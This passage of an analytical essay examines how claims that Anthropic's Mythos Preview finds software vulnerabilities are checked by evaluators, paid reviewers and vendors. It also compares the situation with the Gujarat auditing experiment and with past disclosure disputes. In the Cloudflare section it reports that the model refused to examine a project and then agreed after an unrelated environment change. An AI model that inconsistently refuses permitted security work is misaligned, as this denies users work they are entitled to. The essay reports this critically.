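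AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, far fewer than the 100 million it allows in the simulated networks. Without the limit, success rates would be too high for AISI to calculate a result. The limit lets AISI compare models over time, but it also makes the scores understate what the best models can do.

AISI uses these tasks to estimate how quickly models are improving. In February 2026 it calculated that the length of task a model could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed well above this trend. AISI does not yet know whether progress has permanently sped up or these two models were exceptions.

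Epoch AI's combined index partly solves the problem of easy tests. It puts about fifteen benchmarks on one scale, so newer, harder benchmarks can separate models that tie on older ones. On this scale, GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 1 to 5 months), and Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead (3 to 13). The size of the gap between the two models is uncertain because the intervals are wide.

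The index is only partly independent of Anthropic. Epoch AI did the analysis without the company, but much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from four tests: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's networks and SCONE-bench. Anthropic helped to create SCONE-bench, which measures how much simulated money a model can steal from smart contracts (programs that control cryptocurrency). It also ran Mythos Preview on three of the four tests. If Anthropic had made the same kind of error in all three, combining the scores would not have removed the error.

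Most of the fifteen benchmarks measure how well models exploit flaws. Epoch AI found no public test that was still hard enough to measure how well the best models find flaws in source code. General auditors are therefore weakest at measuring discovery, the ability that vendors see most of.

### The six paid review firms

The firms that review Anthropic's findings judge individual flaws, as a vendor does, but like an auditor, they see findings from many projects, including some that the maintainers have not yet heard about. A firm that confirms a flaw also writes the report for the maintainer. Anthropic chooses and pays the firms.

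In the May figures, reviewers judged 90.6% of 1,752 findings to be real and 62.4% to be high or critical. Anthropic reviewed a few of these findings itself. It then applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, and estimated that nearly 3,900 would be confirmed at that severity. This estimate is reasonable only if the reviewed findings resemble the rest, and Anthropic did not describe them as a random sample.

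The November figure of 94.2%, from 6,376 findings, is not necessarily an improvement on the May figure, which covered only flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. The November figure covers flaws of every severity and includes findings from Anthropic's other Claude models.

Anthropic calls this share the true positive rate, and counts duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer won't fix as true positives. Duplicates don't help the maintainer, but they are fair evidence of ability because the model may have found the flaw independently. Bugs the maintainer won't fix are weaker evidence, because they show that the model can read code accurately but often also that it misjudged what matters to the project.

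The firms can't easily correct for this, because they learn what a maintainer thinks only after sending the report. A review firm could well have judged around 90% of the 45 reports from curl's November scan to be true positives, but the maintainers counted only five as vulnerabilities. Claude's severity ratings have much the same weakness, and the maintainers often lower them.

*Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, criticizes Anthropic for showing the public a "highlight reel" and not how often the model wrongly flagged code. The firms' work partly answers this, since they rejected 367 of the 6,376 findings. But they had not reviewed most of the nearly 38,000 candidates. Anthropic could make the rejection rate much more informative by letting an outside body draw a random sample for the firms to check.

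### What access should auditors have?

Most testers of Mythos Preview had less access than recent research on AI auditing recommends. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes several levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only prompt the model and read its answers, and the developer tells them little about it. They are likely to find only obvious problems this way. A full assessment would probably also require access to other checkpoints and variants of the model, and to the reasoning it writes before answering.

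The same work draws on the European Union's Code of Practice, which AI companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, evaluators should normally have at least 20 business days. That is long enough to run an existing benchmark, but perhaps not to build a new one when the existing ones are too easy for a model.

Brundage and colleagues propose levels of assurance, so that readers can tell a brief check from a thorough audit. They also want auditors to keep assessing a company as its models change. AISI's experience supports this, because its conclusions about Mythos Preview changed within weeks when it received a newer checkpoint. Brundage and colleagues also discuss at length the risks of letting a company pay for its own audit, which apply directly to the six firms.

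### What does the law require?

In the United States, outside evaluation is still mostly voluntary. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act mainly requires companies to publish information about their safety practices, and does not require them to admit outside testers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the act will affect AI governance elsewhere.

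Massachusetts could become the first US state to require independent evaluations of AI models. In July 2026 its Senate approved a requirement for independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risks. The House version of the bill has no such provision (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). The two chambers were still negotiating on 3 December, and the bill will lapse if they do not agree by 5 January 2027.

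Some laboratories now support a legal requirement for outside review. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI endorsed one such proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and place evaluators inside the leading laboratories.

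Such a law would remove one of the main weaknesses of the Mythos Preview tests, which is that they took place only because Anthropic agreed to them. But the evaluators would still not be independent if the laboratory could choose and pay them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public.

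### Do affected vendors have a role?

Proposals for AI auditing mostly concern the developer and the auditor. Brundage and colleagues' main recommendations cover access, levels of assurance, auditors' independence and the audit process, but have no separate heading for people whose software a model might attack. Maintainers of that software could supply threat models, which auditors lack. XBOW found that Mythos Preview needed an explicit threat model to judge findings well, and a project's maintainers are the natural people to write one.

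Vendors already contribute to the benchmarks indirectly. Lee and Brumley could give each model the official patch for a V8 flaw because V8's developers had confirmed and fixed the flaw. Wang and colleagues also used only flaws that the maintainers had fixed. Without that work, neither team would have had a reliable set of real flaws for comparing the models.

A vendor could go further and share with auditors some flaws that it has confirmed but not yet published. These flaws could not have been in the models' training data, so the test would avoid one of the main doubts about both benchmarks. Until it released fixes, the vendor would need to trust the auditors, and the laboratory whose model they were testing, to keep the flaws secret.

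## What do vendors gain or lose by confirming a laboratory's claim?

Auditors who use a vendor's confirmations as evidence depend on the vendor's honesty, and every vendor has a stake in what it confirms. When a vendor confirms a vulnerability, it admits a mistake in its product. Someone has to fix the mistake, customers may have to install an update, and competitors can quote the advisory. The vendor can avoid most of this by classifying the reported flaw as an ordinary bug.

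Vendors also face pressure to confirm a claim. A laboratory can give a vendor early access to a model, pay for the vendor's use of it and mention the vendor in its publicity. A vendor that sells security products may also win customers if people are alarmed about AI.

A vendor's admission of a serious flaw is fairly convincing because it harms the vendor. Praise for the model that found the flaw is weaker evidence, since it does the vendor almost no harm and the laboratory has more reason to reward it. If a company announces that an extraordinary model found 50 flaws in its products, the announcement is better evidence that the flaws exist than that the model is extraordinary.

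Admitting flaws may also have become less embarrassing. In spring 2026, Mozilla and the security company Palo Alto Networks each announced an unusually large number of flaws in their own products. They had the fixes ready and presented the numbers as a sign of diligence.

### Credits, donations and early access

Besides the usage credits of up to $100 million, Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source organisations when it launched Glasswing. Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation received $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation, and the Apache Software Foundation received $1.5 million. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens to use Mythos Preview.

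Parekh, in *Anthropic Mythos earning mythic Cybersecurity pricing*, quotes a report by The Information that Palo Alto Networks quickly used more than $1 million worth of tokens on its own code. Palo Alto Networks did not have to pay because Anthropic was subsidising early testers.

A million dollars in credits is very little to Palo Alto Networks. Analysts expected revenue of $2.94 billion for the quarter that ended in April 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Palo Alto Networks Q3 strong as CEO says Mythos boosted demand*, so the credits were worth about 0.03% of that. The company has much more to gain from demand for its products. Its chief executive, Nikesh Arora, said that Mythos had "increased the terminal value of the entire cybersecurity industry", meaning roughly what investors should think it is worth in the long run.

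Early access is harder to value in money. Anthropic decides who gets the next model, so a partner that wants to keep its access has a reason to be polite in public. Anthropic does not seem to have punished curl for its criticism, since Anthropic's scanning service still examined curl's code in November. But this is weak evidence about how Anthropic would treat a partner, because curl never had direct access to lose.

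Anthropic benefited from its partners' support too, especially as it was preparing to go public. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calls the programme a "fantastic PR move" and complains that many news outlets repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically. He also asserts that Mythos is no better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. One of his readers pointed out that he could not know this without the data he criticises Anthropic for withholding.

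### The confidentiality terms

Glasswing's partners signed agreements that included confidentiality protections. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that there was never a specific non-disclosure agreement for Glasswing and that the partners had asked for the protections. Babu (2026) reports in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* that the partners wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings and worried that attackers would target them.

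In the week before 18 May, Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally disclose their membership and share findings, tools and code with other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public, as long as they followed responsible disclosure norms.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the US Congress, had objected to the restrictions in a letter to Anthropic, arguing that a hospital with access to Mythos should be able to warn smaller hospitals that use similar software. His office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026) presents the change as a response to this letter. But Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice* dates the letter to Monday 18 May, after Anthropic had begun informing its partners.

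The terms make the partners' early statements harder to interpret. If satisfied partners published their results and disappointed ones stayed quiet, the public would see only praise, even if every published statement was true. Palo Alto Networks was able to share favourable early findings in April. Anthropic's spokesperson did not say whether a partner could have published unfavourable ones. Stenberg published unfavourable findings on 11 May, but he was not using the model under the contract he had signed, because the promised access never came.

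Much of what the public knows about the partners' results comes from Anthropic. In its 22 May update, Anthropic wrote that most of its roughly 50 partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, but it named only a few of those partners. It cited favourable results from Cloudflare, Mozilla and XBOW, and left out curl's verdict, which had been public for eleven days.

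### Four vendors compared

| | Mozilla | curl | Cloudflare | Palo Alto Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it received | Bug reports with test cases, then early access | One free scan | Access through Glasswing | Access as a launch partner and over $1 million of free use |
| Commercial interest in alarm | Little | None obvious | Sells protection for websites | Sells security products and services |
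| Verdict on Mythos Preview | Equal to the best human researchers | Hype was "primarily marketing" | "A real step forward" | "Extraordinarily capable", along with other new models |
| Main reservation | Found nothing an elite human could not have found | Might do better on other code | Inconsistent refusals, and other models found many of the same bugs | About 30% false positives, and much human work |

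The vendor that received the least was the least impressed, as one would expect if benefits bias verdicts. But the other three are also large organisations whose engineers could build a harness and get more out of the model. Four cases are too few to separate these explanations.

Palo Alto Networks has the clearest conflict of interest. In *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026), its chief product officer, Klarich, reports that the company scanned more than 130 products and published 26 CVEs covering 75 issues, compared with fewer than five CVEs in a typical month. He says he is confident that the company had not overstated what the models could do, and warns that organisations have three to five months before AI-driven exploits start to become normal. The same post recommends several of the company's own products and its consulting service. By August, the company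 was promoting that service's use of a newer Anthropic model (Palo Alto Networks, *Unit 42 Defends Organizations Against Next-Gen Frontier AI Risks*, 2026).

The size of the improvement depends on whether one counts CVEs or issues. Klarich's figures imply that the company published more than five times as many CVEs as usual. Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026) compares the 75 issues with the usual 5 to 10 a month. Both figures include vulnerabilities found with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so neither measures Mythos Preview alone.

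flyingpenguin's blog post *Palo Alto Defender's Guide Refutes Mythos Claim* objects that commercial scanners have found the same types of flaw in similar products for over twenty years. That is a reason to doubt that the types were new, but it does not show that an older scanner would have found these particular flaws. Klarich told Axios that the models stood out for combining several flaws into a working attack. In some cases, the company might not have disclosed the individual flaws if the models had not combined them.

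Klarich's less flattering remarks deserve more weight than his praise, because he had little to gain by admitting a false positive rate of about 30% or by writing that the models had found new attacks but no new attack techniques. His statement that the models needed an elaborate harness is less clearly against his interest, because his company sells that kind of expertise.

Cloudflare's account is similarly mixed. Cloudflare ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its code repositories and found it better than other models at combining minor bugs into a serious attack, though other models had found a fair number of the same bugs in the same harness. Mythos Preview once refused to examine a project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment. When Cloudflare let the model write its own patches, a few fixed the original bug but broke something else. Cloudflare ends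 the post by saying that its products apply the defensive principles it recommends.

The figure of 2,000 bugs and the favourable comparison with human testers come from Anthropic's update. Cloudflare's own post includes neither. It discusses at length the noise that AI scanning produces, some of which arose because Cloudflare tuned its harness to over-report, but it also says that Mythos Preview's reports took less work to assess. Anthropic's sentence alone gives a more favourable impression than Cloudflare's post.

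Mozilla is less entangled, but it had worked with Anthropic before it got access to the model. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla's April announcement, which describes the early access as part of a "continued collaboration with Anthropic". Anthropic's update lists Mozilla among "external testers", which makes it sound more detached than it was. When Mozilla described the first reports in March, it didn't mention any payment. Its main benefits seem to have been free bug reports, the use of a restricted model and good publicity.

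Stenberg's stake was different. He got the scan for free and thanked Anthropic and Alpha-Omega for it, so he had some reason to be kind. But a short list of findings also makes curl look good, which gave him a mild interest in finding the model unimpressive. In the same post, he wrote that few software projects do as much for security, and some of his readers took the result as praise for the code. Publishing the full log in July was a good remedy, because readers can now judge the rejected findings.

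### How much should a verdict count?

Suppose a laboratory makes a claim that a vendor can check, and a reader thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false. How much the vendor's response should change the reader's mind depends on how often the vendor would confirm a true claim and how often it would confirm a false one. The rates below are invented, since nobody has measured them for real vendors.

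| | Reluctant vendor | Eager partner |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms true claims | 60% | 90% |
| Confirms false claims | 5% | 50% |
| Chance the claim is true after a confirmation | 92% | 64% |
| Chance the claim is true after a denial | 30% | 17% |

If each vendor assesses 100 true claims and 100 false ones, the reluctant vendor confirms 60 of the true claims and 5 of the false ones, so 92% of the claims it confirms are true (60 of 65). The eager partner confirms 90 true claims and 50 false ones, so only 64% of the claims it confirms are true (90 of 140).

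A denial, by contrast, is stronger evidence when it comes from the eager partner. The reluctant vendor denies 40 true claims and 95 false ones, so a claim it denies has a 30% chance of being true (40 of 135). The eager partner denies only 10 true claims and 50 false ones, so a claim it denies has a 17% chance (10 of 60).

Several eager partners could make up for their bias if they judged independently. Four confirmations would then raise the chance to 91%, almost as high as a single confirmation from the reluctant vendor would. But Glasswing's partners used the same model, received similar benefits and could read one another's statements, so four confirmations from them are probably worth much less than four independent ones.

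An eager partner might say nothing instead of denying a claim. If it stayed silent only when it would otherwise have denied the claim, its silence would lower the chance to 17%, just as a denial would. In practice, a company may also stay silent because its lawyers are cautious or it has not finished its repairs, so silence is weaker evidence than a denial.

A vendor can be reluctant to confirm one claim and eager to confirm another. Palo Alto Networks had reasons to play down flaws in its products and reasons to exaggerate the power of the models that found them. The 26 CVEs are therefore stronger evidence than Klarich's description of the models.

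### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in Gujarat, India, measured how much a checker's incentives can distort its reports. Many highly polluting factories there must have an environmental audit every year, and each factory normally chooses and pays its own auditor. Among other safeguards, the rules already barred an audit firm from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row and let the regulator decertify firms that filed false reports.

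These rules did not work well. Factories that reported a payment paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. So some auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment. It covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

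1. They assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
3. They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits.
4. In the second year, they paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The changes made auditors 80% less likely to file such a false report. The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest factories.

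Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. A factory could still bribe a well-paid auditor if there were no repeat measurements, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in business if auditors weren't randomly assigned. They also found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped independently of the other changes.

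Anthropic chooses and pays the security firms that review its findings, much as companies in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. There is no evidence that the security firms file false reports, and software is a very different field. But the experiment suggests that written rules and professional pride may not be enough to keep reviewers honest.

### Which remedies would work for vendors?

An outside body could choose at random which programs a laboratory scans, though it couldn't randomize who owns them. Mozilla wrote in March that Firefox "was not selected at random" but was chosen because it is widely used and closely examined. This was a sensible way to find important bugs, but a laboratory that picks the programs can also pick ones that are likely to produce impressive results or to have friendly vendors.

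Central payment would be easier to copy. Several laboratories could pay into a fund that gives maintainers a fixed fee for each report they assess, whether they accept or reject it. As in Gujarat, the fee would have to cover the cost of doing the work properly. Anthropic's donations partly follow this model, since they go to foundations and not to individual maintainers in return for verdicts, but Anthropic still chose the recipients and amounts. Free access needs a similar rule, and a laboratory could promise a vendor access for a fixed period regardless of what the vendor publishes.

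Repeat checks are probably the most useful remedy. A second expert could reassess a random fifth of a vendor's verdicts, including its rejections. If the vendor had misjudged 10 of 100 reports, a random check of 20 would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of those mistakes. Anyone can already recheck curl's verdicts using its public issues, but the second expert would need confidential access to check those of a company with secret code.

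Paying vendors for accuracy would be harder. In Gujarat, the auditors and the colleges measured the same pollutants with the same methods, so the researchers could calculate how much their readings differed. No instrument measures severity, and two competent experts can disagree about it. A regulator can also decertify an inaccurate auditor, but a vendor stays in charge of its software even if it judges reports badly. Publishing how often a second expert disagreed with the vendor might be the closest substitute.

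### Does European law discourage denial?

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to tell the authorities when attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their products. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. In *Get Ready*, Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) expect these duties to increase pressure on companies to fix such vulnerabilities and tell customers about them.

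The reporting duties do not cover most of what AI models find. According to TechTarget, they apply to flaws that attackers have exploited, not to routine bugs or to flaws that the manufacturer fixed before anyone exploited them. Klarich knew of no attacks using his company's 75 issues, and VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited less than 0.5% of the CVEs it traced to Anthropic. A vendor that wrongly dismisses an AI-written report will therefore rarely break the reporting rules.

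The law could still make vendors more careful about rejecting reports. If attackers later exploit a flaw that a vendor dismissed, the vendor must report it within a day, and its own records may include the earlier warning.

But the law may also give vendors a reason not to look too closely for attacks, because their duty to report begins when they become aware of exploitation. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that a customer's complaint or a news report can trigger this duty, but that manufacturers do not have to search their old products. On balance, the law probably discourages denial slightly. That effect may grow in December 2027, when the full product rules begin to apply (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

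### What a test case can settle

A good test case may do more to keep a vendor honest than any of these rules. If Mozilla had denied the first flaws that Anthropic reported, Anthropic could have published its test cases after the disclosure deadline, and anyone with an old copy of Firefox could have checked them. A test case also discourages a vendor from confirming a flaw that doesn't exist, because outsiders can run the test and see that nothing happens.

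In the example above, the eager partner's confirmation was weak evidence because the partner confirmed half of all false claims. If public test cases reduced that share to 5%, its confirmation would raise the chance that a claim is true to 95%, even though the partner was just as eager.

This only works when outsiders can run the test. They can for Firefox and curl, and often for commercial products, but not for Cloudflare's internal systems. Test cases for serious flaws also usually stay private until a fix is available, so a vendor's interests can more easily influence what it says in the first months.

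Even with a public test case, the judgment of whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability can still be biased. In curl's May scan, documentation written by the maintainers decided three of the five cases.

A test case provides the least evidence about how good the model is, so it is a weak check on statements like "a real step forward". Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks had the most to gain commercially from such statements. In their May posts, neither company published what it had spent on each model or how many flaws each model had found.

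## How were disputed security claims settled in the past?

Security researchers were reporting flaws to reluctant companies long before AI could find any. When an outsider says a product is unsafe, the company often disagrees, and customers have to decide whom to believe. Many of the older disputes are over, so we can compare a company's first answer with what it later admitted.

### Cisco and the router attack

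In January 2005 Cisco, whose routers direct much of the internet's traffic, announced a flaw that could make a router restart. Internet Security Systems (ISS), a firm that sold protection against attacks on such flaws, asked for details, but Cisco refused to provide them. ISS then told one of its researchers, Michael Lynn, to take apart Cisco's router software and find the flaw himself.

Lynn found a different flaw, which he thought would let an attacker take control of the router. *Router Flaw Is a Ticking Bomb* (Zetter, 2005) gives his account of what followed. Cisco replied that ISS was lying and that nobody could run their own code on its routers. On 14 June, ISS showed the attack to a Cisco engineer in Atlanta, whose "jaw hit the ground". Cisco had already released a fix, but Lynn says it had not told customers how serious the flaw was.

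Lynn was due to speak at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Cisco asked him to wait a year and threatened to sue when he refused. It also had workers tear 20 pages about the talk out of the conference programme. Lynn resigned from ISS and gave the talk on 27 July.

Cisco's first public response was that Lynn had disclosed no new vulnerability and had only explored ways to exploit known ones (quoted in Schneier, 2005, *Cisco Harasses Security Researcher*). The next day, in its *Statement on Federal District Court Injunction (Black Hat Presentation)* (2005), Cisco objected to how Lynn disclosed the flaw and to his use of its code. By then, Lynn and the conference had agreed to a permanent injunction against discussing the talk further. On 29 July, Cisco confirmed that an attacker could run code on the routers, but only from the same local network and only if the router was using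 IPv6, a newer system of internet addresses (Naraine, 2005, *Cisco Comes Clean on Extent of IOS Flaw*).

Cisco's first public answer was accurate but overlooked what was new in the research. Black Hat's founder agrees in *Implications of the Lynn Cisco Research, and Moving Forward* (Moss, 2005) that the vulnerability was already known. But nobody had shown before that an attacker could use such a flaw to take over a Cisco router reliably. The PHP maintainers made a similar mistake in 2024.

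No neutral party ruled on Lynn's claim. The injunction concerned secrecy, and the CERT Coordination Center's public warning about the flaw, *Cisco IOS vulnerable to DoS or arbitrary code execution* (2005), relied mainly on information from Cisco. The demonstration in June seems to have convinced Cisco's engineer, but customers heard nothing for another six weeks. By the time Cisco confirmed the danger, it had little secrecy left to protect, because Lynn's slides were on several popular websites less than a day after the injunction (Tech Monitor, 2005).

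ISS had its own interest in the outcome. Lynn says some of its managers wanted to give the working exploit to their sales engineers because it would hurt Cisco. This is only his account, and he had just fallen out with them. But nobody needed to trust ISS's motives once Cisco had seen the attack work.

### Publication deadlines

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, tries to prevent delays like Cisco's by setting a publication date in advance. Its researchers had previously spent over a decade letting vendors choose the date. During that time, according to Google Project Zero (2019), many fixes took more than six months and some never came.

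Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a vendor has 90 days from the report to release a fix. If it does, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix, to give users time to update. If there is no fix by day 90, the team publishes anyway. Vendors can get 14 extra days if they have a fix scheduled. According to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015), the team introduced this extension just after it had disclosed unfixed flaws at Apple and Microsoft. For flaws that attackers are already using, the limit is 7 days.

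In July 2025 the team began a trial in which it also announces each report within about a week. The notice names the vendor, the product and the deadline, but gives no technical details (Willis, 2025). Outsiders can therefore see that a claim exists, and when they will be able to check it, before the vendor has said anything.

The deadlines seem to work. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 within the extra 14 days. Only 60, or about 3%, became public without a fix. The team has no control group, though, and vendors' security work may have improved for other reasons over those ten years.

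Project Zero's most useful rule for settling disputes is that when a vendor rejects a report, the team publishes the technical details, labels the case "WontFix" and adds its own assessment of the vendor's reasons. Publication does no damage if the vendor is right that the flaw is harmless, but if the vendor is wrong, everyone can see the mistake, including attackers. Project Zero says that vendors judge its reports more carefully as a result, and that serious disagreements about severity are rare.

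Google has an interest in these disputes because it competes with many of the companies whose flaws it publishes. That interest would matter more if Google also settled the disputes, but its disclosure deadline only guarantees that other people will eventually get the evidence.

Project Zero's argument for publishing unfixed flaws may be weaker than its record. The team argues that a typical report contains only one part of an attack, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could have managed without the report. That was reasonable in 2019, but Mythos Preview has since turned many known flaws into working attacks, so a published flaw is probably more useful to an unskilled attacker than it used to be. Anthropic decided to shorten its own deadlines because of a different danger, that attackers will find the same flaws themselves.

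### St. Jude Medical's heart devices

A deadline helps only if the finder eventually publishes the evidence. In 2016 the investment firm Muddy Waters published an accusation but deliberately withheld the evidence.

Muddy Waters is a short seller, so it profits when a company's share price falls. On 25 August it released a report alleging dangerous flaws in the pacemakers and other heart devices of St. Jude Medical, an American manufacturer. The report was based on findings that the security firm MedSec had taken to Muddy Waters about three months earlier. St. Jude got no warning. According to *St. Jude says report by short sellers 'false and misleading'*, Muddy Waters agreed to pay MedSec a fee and a percentage of any profits. St. Jude's shares fell by as much as 10% the day the report came out.

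St. Jude replied on 26 August that the researchers had used a "flawed test methodology on outdated software". In early September it sued both firms, accusing them of spreading false information to lower its share price, as Fortune's *St. Jude Is Suing Short Seller Muddy Waters* (2016) reports.

An outside team's findings soon seemed to support the company. The University of Michigan's *Holes found in report on St. Jude medical device security* (2016) reports that specialists in medical device security and a cardiologist repeated some of the experiments. They saw the same error messages that Muddy Waters had taken as signs of a successful attack, but found that the messages did not mean the device had stopped working. Pressman's *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say* (2016) reports that one of the researchers, Kevin Fu, called the evidence "inconclusive" but did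 not call the report false.

The Michigan team could test only what Muddy Waters had published, and NetSec.news quotes the firm's reply that it had withheld the details to avoid helping hackers. The team had shown that the public evidence was weak, but it was easy to overlook that the flaws might still exist. The public evidence likewise leaves open whether the thousands of Mythos Preview findings that Anthropic has not yet described are real.

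The two accused firms then relied on a report by the security company Bishop Fox. According to *Preliminary Expert Report of Carl D. Livitt* (Livitt, 2016), the reviewers reproduced MedSec's attacks where they could, using devices and technical details from MedSec. The Lincoln Daily News reported that Livitt concluded the security claims were "by and large, accurate". One reviewer, the cryptographer Matthew Green, discloses in *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical* that Bishop Fox paid him for his time. The reviewers had the access that the Michigan team lacked, but their report was evidence for one side of a lawsuit.

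The US government did not confirm the flaw in St. Jude's home transmitter until 9 January 2017. *St. Jude Merlin@home Transmitter Vulnerability (Update A)* (2017), an advisory from the federal cybersecurity team ICS-CERT, explains that the transmitter did not verify the identity of the computers at each end of its connection, so an attacker might interfere with the messages. The advisory rates the flaw's severity at 8.9 out of 10, although exploiting it would take a skilled attacker. It also records that St. Jude had validated the flaw itself and that an outside firm had checked the repair.

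This confirmed much less than Muddy Waters had alleged. RAPS, a society of medical regulation professionals, noted that month that the recall Muddy Waters had predicted had not happened. But the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later recalled St. Jude's pacemakers, which RAPS reported was the agency's first recall over a cybersecurity risk.

The FDA could also examine the company's own records, which no outside tester could. Its inspectors found that St. Jude had paid for an independent security review in 2014 and then left the findings out of its risk assessments. Walker reports in *FDA Warns on Abbott's St. Jude Pacemakers and Defibrillators* that the omission made the risks look acceptable when several were not under control. The FDA also wrote in its warning letter that the company had not followed its own procedures when it evaluated the August 2016 report. Abbott, which had bought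 St. Jude by then, still defended the lawsuit, according to DOTmed's *FDA warns Abbott on heart device battery, cybersecurity issues*.

Investors were no better at judging the claim. The shares had recovered most of their losses by early September 2016, according to MD+DI's *St. Jude Medical Strikes Back*. The government confirmed the flaw four months later. The share price was a poor signal anyway, because Abbott had already agreed to buy the company for $25 billion.

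### AMD's processors

CTS Labs, a small Israeli security firm, gave the chipmaker AMD less than a day's notice before announcing 13 flaws in AMD's processors and chipsets on 13 March 2018. It withheld the technical details from the public. It said on its website that it might have a financial interest in the share prices of the companies it wrote about. The same day, the short seller Viceroy Research argued in a report that the flaws made AMD's shares worthless.

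Many security experts were suspicious. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, said the announcement looked more like an attempt to manipulate the share price than a security warning. But CTS Labs had paid Trail of Bits, an established security company, to check the full details and the exploit code. Trail of Bits' chief executive, Dan Guido, publicly confirmed that the flaws were real and that the code worked.

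AMD avoided St. Jude's mistake of denying the claims. Its first statement complained about the lack of notice and said it was investigating. On 20 March it acknowledged the flaws and promised fixes within weeks. It also pointed out that an attacker would first need administrator access to the computer, which already allows a great deal of harm. Trail of Bits likewise saw no immediate risk for most users.

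CTS Labs was right that the flaws were real, but the alarm about their consequences was greatly exaggerated. Confirming only that the flaws existed would have made the announcement seem more accurate than it was.

| | Cisco, 2005 | St. Jude, 2016 | AMD, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants' financial interest | ISS sold protection against attacks | A bet against the shares, with profits shared | A possible interest in the share price |
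| Vendor's first public answer | Nothing new | False and misleading | Investigating |
| Who saw the full evidence early | Cisco | The claimants and their hired reviewers | AMD and a paid reviewer |
| Time from publication to the vendor's confirmation | 2 days | Up to 137 days | 7 days |
| What the claimants exaggerated | Little about the flaw itself | The immediate consequences | The consequences |

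In all three disputes, people who stood to gain had found real flaws. This doesn't show that such people are usually right, since these cases are famous partly because the flaws were real, and most false alarms are forgotten. But the cases do suggest that financial interests distort claims about a flaw's consequences more than claims about its existence, probably because an invented flaw is much easier to expose than an exaggerated consequence.

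The vendors that had seen the attack or the technical details by the time of publication confirmed the flaws soonest. St. Jude's engineers had to work from a report that lacked the important parts, so the claimants were responsible for some of the delay.

### An attack in front of witnesses

Researchers can prove that an attack works without publishing it by performing it at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest that began in Vancouver in 2007. The Zero Day Initiative, part of the security company Trend Micro, organises the contest.

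Under the Zero Day Initiative's rules for the May 2026 contest in Berlin, each contestant registers a target, such as Firefox or Windows, which the organisers install in its latest version with the usual settings. The contestant has three ten-minute attempts. The attack must get past the target's defences and run the contestant's own code, and for some targets it must launch with a single command and continue without further help. The organisers also choose protected information that the attack must retrieve, so a contestant can't succeed by faking what appears on the screen.

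At Pwn2Own, a successful contestant immediately hands over the exploit and a paper explaining each flaw. The organisers pass these to the vendor, which has 90 days to release a fix before the flaws become public, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin*. Vendors and contestants can discuss the flaws on the spot, as Trend Micro's *Pwn2Own* notes.

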